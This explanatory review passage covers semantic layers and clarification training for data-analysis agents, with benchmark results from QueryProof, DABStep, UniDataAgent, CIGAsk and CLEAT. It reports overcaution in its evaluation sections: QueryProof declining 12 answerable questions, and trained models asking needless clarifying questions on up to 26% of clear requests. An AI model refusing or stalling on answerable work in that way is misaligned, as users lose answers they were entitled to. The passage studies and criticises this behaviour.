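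| Field | Net sales | Last quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Also called | "Sales after refunds" | "Previous quarter" |
| Meaning | Gross sales minus refunds | The latest complete fiscal quarter before the date of the request |
| Calculation | SUM(gross_sales) − SUM(refunds) | Fiscal years start on 1 February, so on 10 May 2026 use 1 February to 30 April 2026 |
| Choices made | A refund counts in the month the store pays it, not the month of the original sale | Days start at midnight local time, not UTC |
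| Not the same as | Gross sales | The calendar quarter, or the past three months |
| Owner | Finance | Finance |

People are most likely to forget the "choices made" row, and it is also the hardest for an agent to work out, because another careful person could have chosen differently.

With these entries, "What were each store's net sales last quarter?" has one reading, which gives $75,000 for North and $112,000 for South. "Which store did best last quarter?" is still underspecified because the firm hasn't defined "best", but now only the choice between totals and averages changes the winner. From February to April, South has the higher total and North the higher average per order, whether the agent uses gross or net sales.

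### Flagging a term with two definitions

A semantic layer can also show that a term is ambiguous. In *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy*, Lee (2026) describes QueryProof, an analytics agent built on a model with 7 billion parameters. Fixed rules, not the model, decide whether the agent answers. It looks for the longest phrase in the question that matches an entry in the layer. "Gross revenue" matches one metric, so the agent continues. "Revenue" alone matches two, so it asks which one the user means. It also asks for clarification when a phrase matches only concepts that the layer leaves undefined, and it declines to answer when the data doesn't cover the requested period.

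Lee also tried letting the model choose between the matching definitions. This avoided a few needless clarifying questions but led to four times as many unwarranted answers to ambiguous requests, so the option is off by default.

The rule can lead the agent to ask needless questions because it counts matching definitions without comparing their results. Suppose someone at the two-store firm asks which store had higher total sales last quarter. "Sales" matches both gross and net sales, so the agent would ask which one the person meant, even though South had higher sales by both measures.

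Lee tested QueryProof on 80 questions about two synthetic databases. The table shows how often each system responded correctly, whether that meant answering, asking or declining.

| Type of question | Number | QueryProof (7B) | Same 7B model, definitions but no rules | 32B model, no definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 32 | 50% | 41% | 50% |
| Ambiguous | 16 | 25% | 19% | 0% |
| Unanswerable from the data | 16 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
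| Column renamed or retired | 8 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Forbidden action | 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All | 80 | 54% | 30% | 30% |

Lee mainly compares QueryProof with the 32B model, which never saw the definitions. Comparing it with the 7B model that could look them up is a fairer test of the rules. That model handled three of the 16 ambiguous questions correctly and QueryProof handled four, so most of QueryProof's lead came from recognising missing data and retired columns.

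The test also never used the rule that flags "revenue". Lee acknowledges that all 16 ambiguous questions came from two templates about undefined concepts. Questions with two competing definitions appeared only in the sets Lee used during development. The rule is sensible, but nobody has shown how well it works on new questions.

QueryProof was also very cautious. It answered 24 of the 40 answerable questions, all correctly, but declined 12 and asked for unnecessary clarification on the other four.

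### How much the definitions themselves help

Definitions usually come with tools for looking them up and an instruction to do so. In *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?*, Ye (2026) separates these effects on DABStep, a benchmark of questions about payments data. Each agent worked in four set-ups:

- *Tables only*: the agent sees the tables and columns.
- *Blank definitions*: the agent also has the lookup tools and the instruction to use them, but every definition is empty.
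- *Manual*: the benchmark's whole manual is in the prompt, without the lookup tools.
- *Definitions*: the agent has the lookup tools and definitions that Ye wrote from the manual.

These are the shares of hard questions that the agents answered correctly:

| Model | Tables only | Blank definitions | Manual | Definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 13.9% | 19.3% | 22.9% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 22.6% | 22.6% | 42.9% | 56.6% |
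| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.9% | 38.0% | 23.8% | 68.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.0% | 51.2% | 50.3% | 77.4% |

The blank tools added 0 to 15 percentage points, and filling in the definitions added another 26 to 36. These scores are a few points too high because Ye had to reconstruct the benchmark's hidden answers. When the benchmark's operators graded GLM, it still scored 51.9% with the definitions, compared with 18.8% with the manual.

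One question asks for the average fee that NexPay, a card scheme, would charge for a €50 credit transaction. In the table of fee rules, a blank field means that the rule applies to every value, so the agent must include both the rules marked "credit" and those where that field is blank. The agent with the definitions included both and got 0.352294. The agents with only the tables or the manual left out the rules with the blank field and got 0.353053, although the manual explains the convention. Ye suggests that a convention like this is easier to apply when the agent can fetch it separately than when it sits in the middle of a 24,000-character prompt.

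The definitions also settled some questions that the manual had left open. In fee table fields that contain lists, an empty list, not a blank, means "applies to every value". The manual never mentions this, so Ye worked it out from the data and wrote it into the definitions. Reversing that one decision changes the answer to 87 of 97 questions in one group. Some of the lead over the manual therefore came from resolving ambiguities in advance, and Ye didn't test a version without those decisions.

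A firm writes definitions to resolve ambiguities in advance. Whoever writes them has a lot of influence, because an agent will repeat a bad decision in every report.

The definitions helped only with questions about fees, the subject they covered. On the 30 to 38 hard questions about other subjects, any advantage for agents with the definitions over agents with the manual was small enough to be chance. On easy questions, all four models did better with the manual.

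A firm can also store common calculations as ready-made queries. Ye turned the definitions into queries that gave the right answer to all 176 questions they covered. Agents that wrote their own queries from the same definitions got 61% to 95% of those questions right.

### A test on a company's own questions

*UniDataAgent* (Duan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in use at China Unicom, a telecoms company. The system drafts definitions from database descriptions and business documents, checks them for gaps and conflicts, and tests them on typical questions. This took a few hours for 27 tables, compared with about a week by hand.

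On 40 real business questions, the system got 38 right (95.0%). An agent that searched business documents and had to infer the definitions got 29 right (72.5%). The results by type of question were:

| Type of question | Number | Document search | UniDataAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right metric, period or group | 22 | 18 | 20 |
| Comparing every region | 11 | 7 | 11 |
| Interpreting several metrics together | 7 | 4 | 7 |

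The first row is closest to the metric and temporal gaps in vague requests, and UniDataAgent led by only two questions there. It gained more on questions that required complete coverage or consistent use of several metrics. UniDataAgent also had expert-written procedures and checks on its results, so the definitions may not explain the whole difference. Each question had one reference answer, so the test doesn't show what the system does when two readings are equally reasonable.

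### What definitions cannot settle

People use terms that nobody has defined. If a manager asks about "loyal customers" and the closest entry in the shared definitions is "repeat customers", the agent shouldn't assume they are the same. It can ask what the manager means, and the firm can add the answer as a new entry if it applies to everyone.

Departments may also need different definitions. Finance might deduct a refund when the store pays it, while marketing deducts it from the campaign that produced the sale. Software can find such a conflict, but it can't decide which version the firm should use. Duan and colleagues recommend expert approval for unresolved or high-impact changes. If both versions are useful, the firm can keep them under separate names. A rule like Lee's will then prompt a question whenever someone just says "net sales".

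A user may also mean something other than the official definition. A manager who has just joined from a firm with calendar quarters might say "last quarter" and mean January to March. The agent will look up the official definition and use February to April, with no sign that the manager meant other months. The answer should therefore include the dates, even when the term has only one definition.

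Finally, the definition itself may be wrong or out of date. QueryProof checks each query before and after it runs, but Lee points out that both checks rely on the same semantic layer, so an error in a definition can pass both. The firm has to review its definitions whenever its accounting rules or databases change.

### Rewarding a question by its reply

Training is meant to help where definitions leave gaps. Prompts can make an agent ask more often, but they usually lead to more needless questions too. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) presents CIGAsk, a training method that rewards a model separately for asking useful questions and for asking at the right time.

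One training example asks, "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?" The accompanying table gives figures for 2018 and 2019, and the user means 2019. Training works as follows:

1. The model attempts the question five times. In each attempt it can ask the user up to three questions before it answers. GPT-4o plays the user and knows the intended year.
2. After each reply, a frozen copy of the model calculates how likely the correct answer is. It then repeats the calculation with the reply removed.
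3. The model earns a reward for its question based on the difference between the two.
4. At the end of the attempt, the model earns a reward for how closely its answer matches the correct one, and a bonus or penalty for whether it should have asked.
5. Training makes the choices in the more successful attempts more likely.

The value of a reply in step 3 is

log P(correct answer, with the reply) − log P(correct answer, without the reply)

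The method limits this value to between −0.5 and 2, then multiplies it by 0.3 to get the reward. For example, if the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.3 to 0.9, the value is log(0.9 ÷ 0.3) ≈ 1.10 and the reward is about 0.33. "Which period are you asking about?" could get a reward of about this size because the reply identifies 2019. "Could you provide more context?" gets a reward of about 0 because the user only repeats the original question, which leaves the probability at about 0.3.

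The copy is frozen so that the scoring doesn't shift as the model changes. When Li and colleagues let the model in training score its own questions, its average answer score fell from 0.795 to 0.607, where 1 is a perfect match.

This reward applies only if the model asks something, so it can't penalise a model for staying silent. The bonus in step 4 covers that, using a label that says whether the request is ambiguous:

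| Label | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

The next table shows the effect of each reward on PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial reports. All versions use the same 7B model.

| Version | Answer score | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted to ask or answer, no training | 0.481 | 33% | 41% |
| Trained to imitate example conversations | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
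| Then rewarded for answers only | 0.683 | 9% | 4% |
| Answers and useful replies | 0.736 | 17% | 4% |
| Answers and asking at the right time | 0.744 | 76% | 17% |
| All three rewards | 0.795 | 87% | 26% |

Training the model to imitate example conversations didn't teach it to ask clarifying questions at all, although the examples contained them. Rewarding useful replies improved its answers but barely changed how often it asked. The reward for timing had the largest effect on how often it asked, but also led it to ask more unnecessary questions.

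The fully trained model asks for clarification on 26% of clear questions, and only about 16% of PACIFIC's questions are ambiguous. Out of 1,000 questions, it would therefore ask for clarification on about 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones, so about six in ten of its requests would be unnecessary. The same method did much better with Gemma-2-9B, which asked for clarification on 81% of ambiguous questions and 3% of clear ones.

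### Comparing asking with carrying on

A reply can make the right answer more likely even if the agent would have found that answer anyway. In *CLEAT*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measure what asking adds by running the agent five times from the same point in a task. Two runs carry on without asking, two start with one question, and one starts with a different question. The value of a question is the average score of the runs that asked it minus the average score of the runs that didn't ask anything.

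A small additional model learns to predict this value, and the agent asks a question if the prediction is above zero. The agent trains on the same runs, so it also learns to use the replies. As the agent improves, a question may become more or less useful, so Huang and colleagues measure the value throughout training.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) train a separate model, called a clarifier, that monitors an agent handling customer service requests and can send the user a question after each action. The reward is the increase in the probability of the user's full goal, averaged over the words that describe it.

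The three methods can reward the same clarifying question differently. Suppose a manager asks which store had the higher average sale per order last quarter, and the agent is judged only on naming the right store. "Last quarter" could mean either of two quarters, but North is the correct answer for both. If the agent asks which quarter the manager means, Deng and colleagues' method would reward the question because the reply reveals part of the manager's goal. CIGAsk should give it little reward because the reply doesn't change the correct answer, and CLEAT should give it none if the agent would have named North without asking.

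Huang and colleagues compared CLEAT with 13 other approaches in ten settings, all using the same 4B model. One approach trained the model with Deng and colleagues' reward. These are the scores in five of the settings, in percent:

| Setting | Untrained | Deng and colleagues' reward | Best other approach | CLEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 26.7 | 43.8 | 50.5 | 63.7 |
| Deciding whether an instruction needs a question | 65.7 | 66.7 | 77.5 | 84.0 |
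| Answering with information missing | 38.7 | 42.9 | 46.3 | 48.4 |
| Airline customer service | 23.8 | 25.0 | 33.3 | 35.0 |
| Retail customer service | 20.9 | 18.0 | 30.0 | 32.5 |

CLEAT had the highest average in all ten settings. Its lead over the next best approach was large for travel planning and for deciding whether to ask. In the other seven settings scored in percent, the lead was less than 3 points, often no more than the variation between training runs.

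The clarifier did better when its creators, Deng and colleagues, tested it with five agents. The 1.7B model, trained on retail tasks, raised average success from 23.6% without a clarifier to 27.3%. An untrained 8B clarifier asked more than twice as many questions (2.6 per task, compared with 1.2) and lowered success slightly, to 23.0%. In a smaller comparison with one agent, rewarding questions that a model judge rated highly also reduced success, from 15.4% to 13.2%.

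Fewer questions don't necessarily mean less over-asking, and Deng and colleagues don't report how often the clarifier asked about requests that were already clear. We can calculate a minimum for CLEAT, which asked about 85.6% of underspecified instructions and made the right decision on 84.0% of all instructions. Its accuracy on the clear ones must have been below 84.0%, so it asked needlessly about more than 16% of them.

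### Unfamiliar tasks and real users

| Method | Hardest test of transfer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CIGAsk | General-knowledge questions from two new datasets | Asked about 5.6% and 9.4% of questions |
| CLEAT | Two new environments from a collection used in training | Higher average scores than every other approach |
| Deng and colleagues' clarifier | Airline tasks after training on retail tasks | Success rose from 24.5% to 29.9% |

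Li and colleagues say that CIGAsk transfers across datasets, but for two of its three main datasets they retrained the model with the same settings. On the general-knowledge questions, which it hadn't trained on, it answered about as well as the original model when it wasn't allowed to ask. This shows that the training did no harm, but not that the model's questions helped. Its low question rates are also hard to interpret. A rate of 9.4% on one of the new datasets could mean restraint or under-asking, because annotators marked 79% of questions as ambiguous in another dataset that draws on the same source.

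The airline test is the best evidence that a model can learn to ask clarifying questions in one kind of work and then do so in another, because the tools and tasks differed from those in training. The clarifier also worked with agents it hadn't trained with. But the test has only 50 tasks, so the average gain is fewer than three tasks per agent.

All three studies trained small models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The best current agents are far more capable, and they may gain less from this training, or more if they use the replies better.

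None of the three studies tested real users. CIGAsk's results also show how much the training depends on good replies. When Li and colleagues used a 3B model instead of GPT-4o to simulate the user, the trained model's question rate on ambiguous requests fell from 87% to 46%. In a check of eight cases, the smaller simulated user's reply fitted its own goal only once. Managers who answer carelessly, or who haven't decided what they want, could cause similar problems if a developer trained a model on their replies.

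### What an "ambiguous" label takes for granted

CIGAsk's second reward relies on annotators' judgements of whether each question is ambiguous, but treats them as facts about the question. An accountant may find "operating income" clear when an annotator doesn't. Li and colleagues warn that the trained model inherits the annotators' judgements and may treat people unevenly depending on how they phrase things.

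The label also treats asking as the right response. A model that states its assumption, or gives clearly labeled figures for both 2018 and 2019, still receives the −0.3 penalty for not asking. Missed and needless questions carry the same penalty, whether the mistake would waste a few seconds of the user's time or lead to a wrong payment. A firm could change these numbers to match its own costs. When Li and colleagues changed the size of the bonus and penalty from 0.3 to 0.1 or 0.5, the answer score dropped to about 0.70, but each result comes from a single training run, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

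CLEAT and the method from Deng and colleagues work without this label, but they need a known goal for every training task. They therefore also assume that the user has chosen a goal before the agent asks.

A label can also become wrong when the firm writes a new definition. "Last quarter" is ambiguous at the two-store firm only until finance adds a definition. A model that has learned to ask for clarification whenever it sees the phrase may keep asking after that. Developers could avoid this by training on the same request with and without the definition, and labelling it ambiguous only when the definition is missing.
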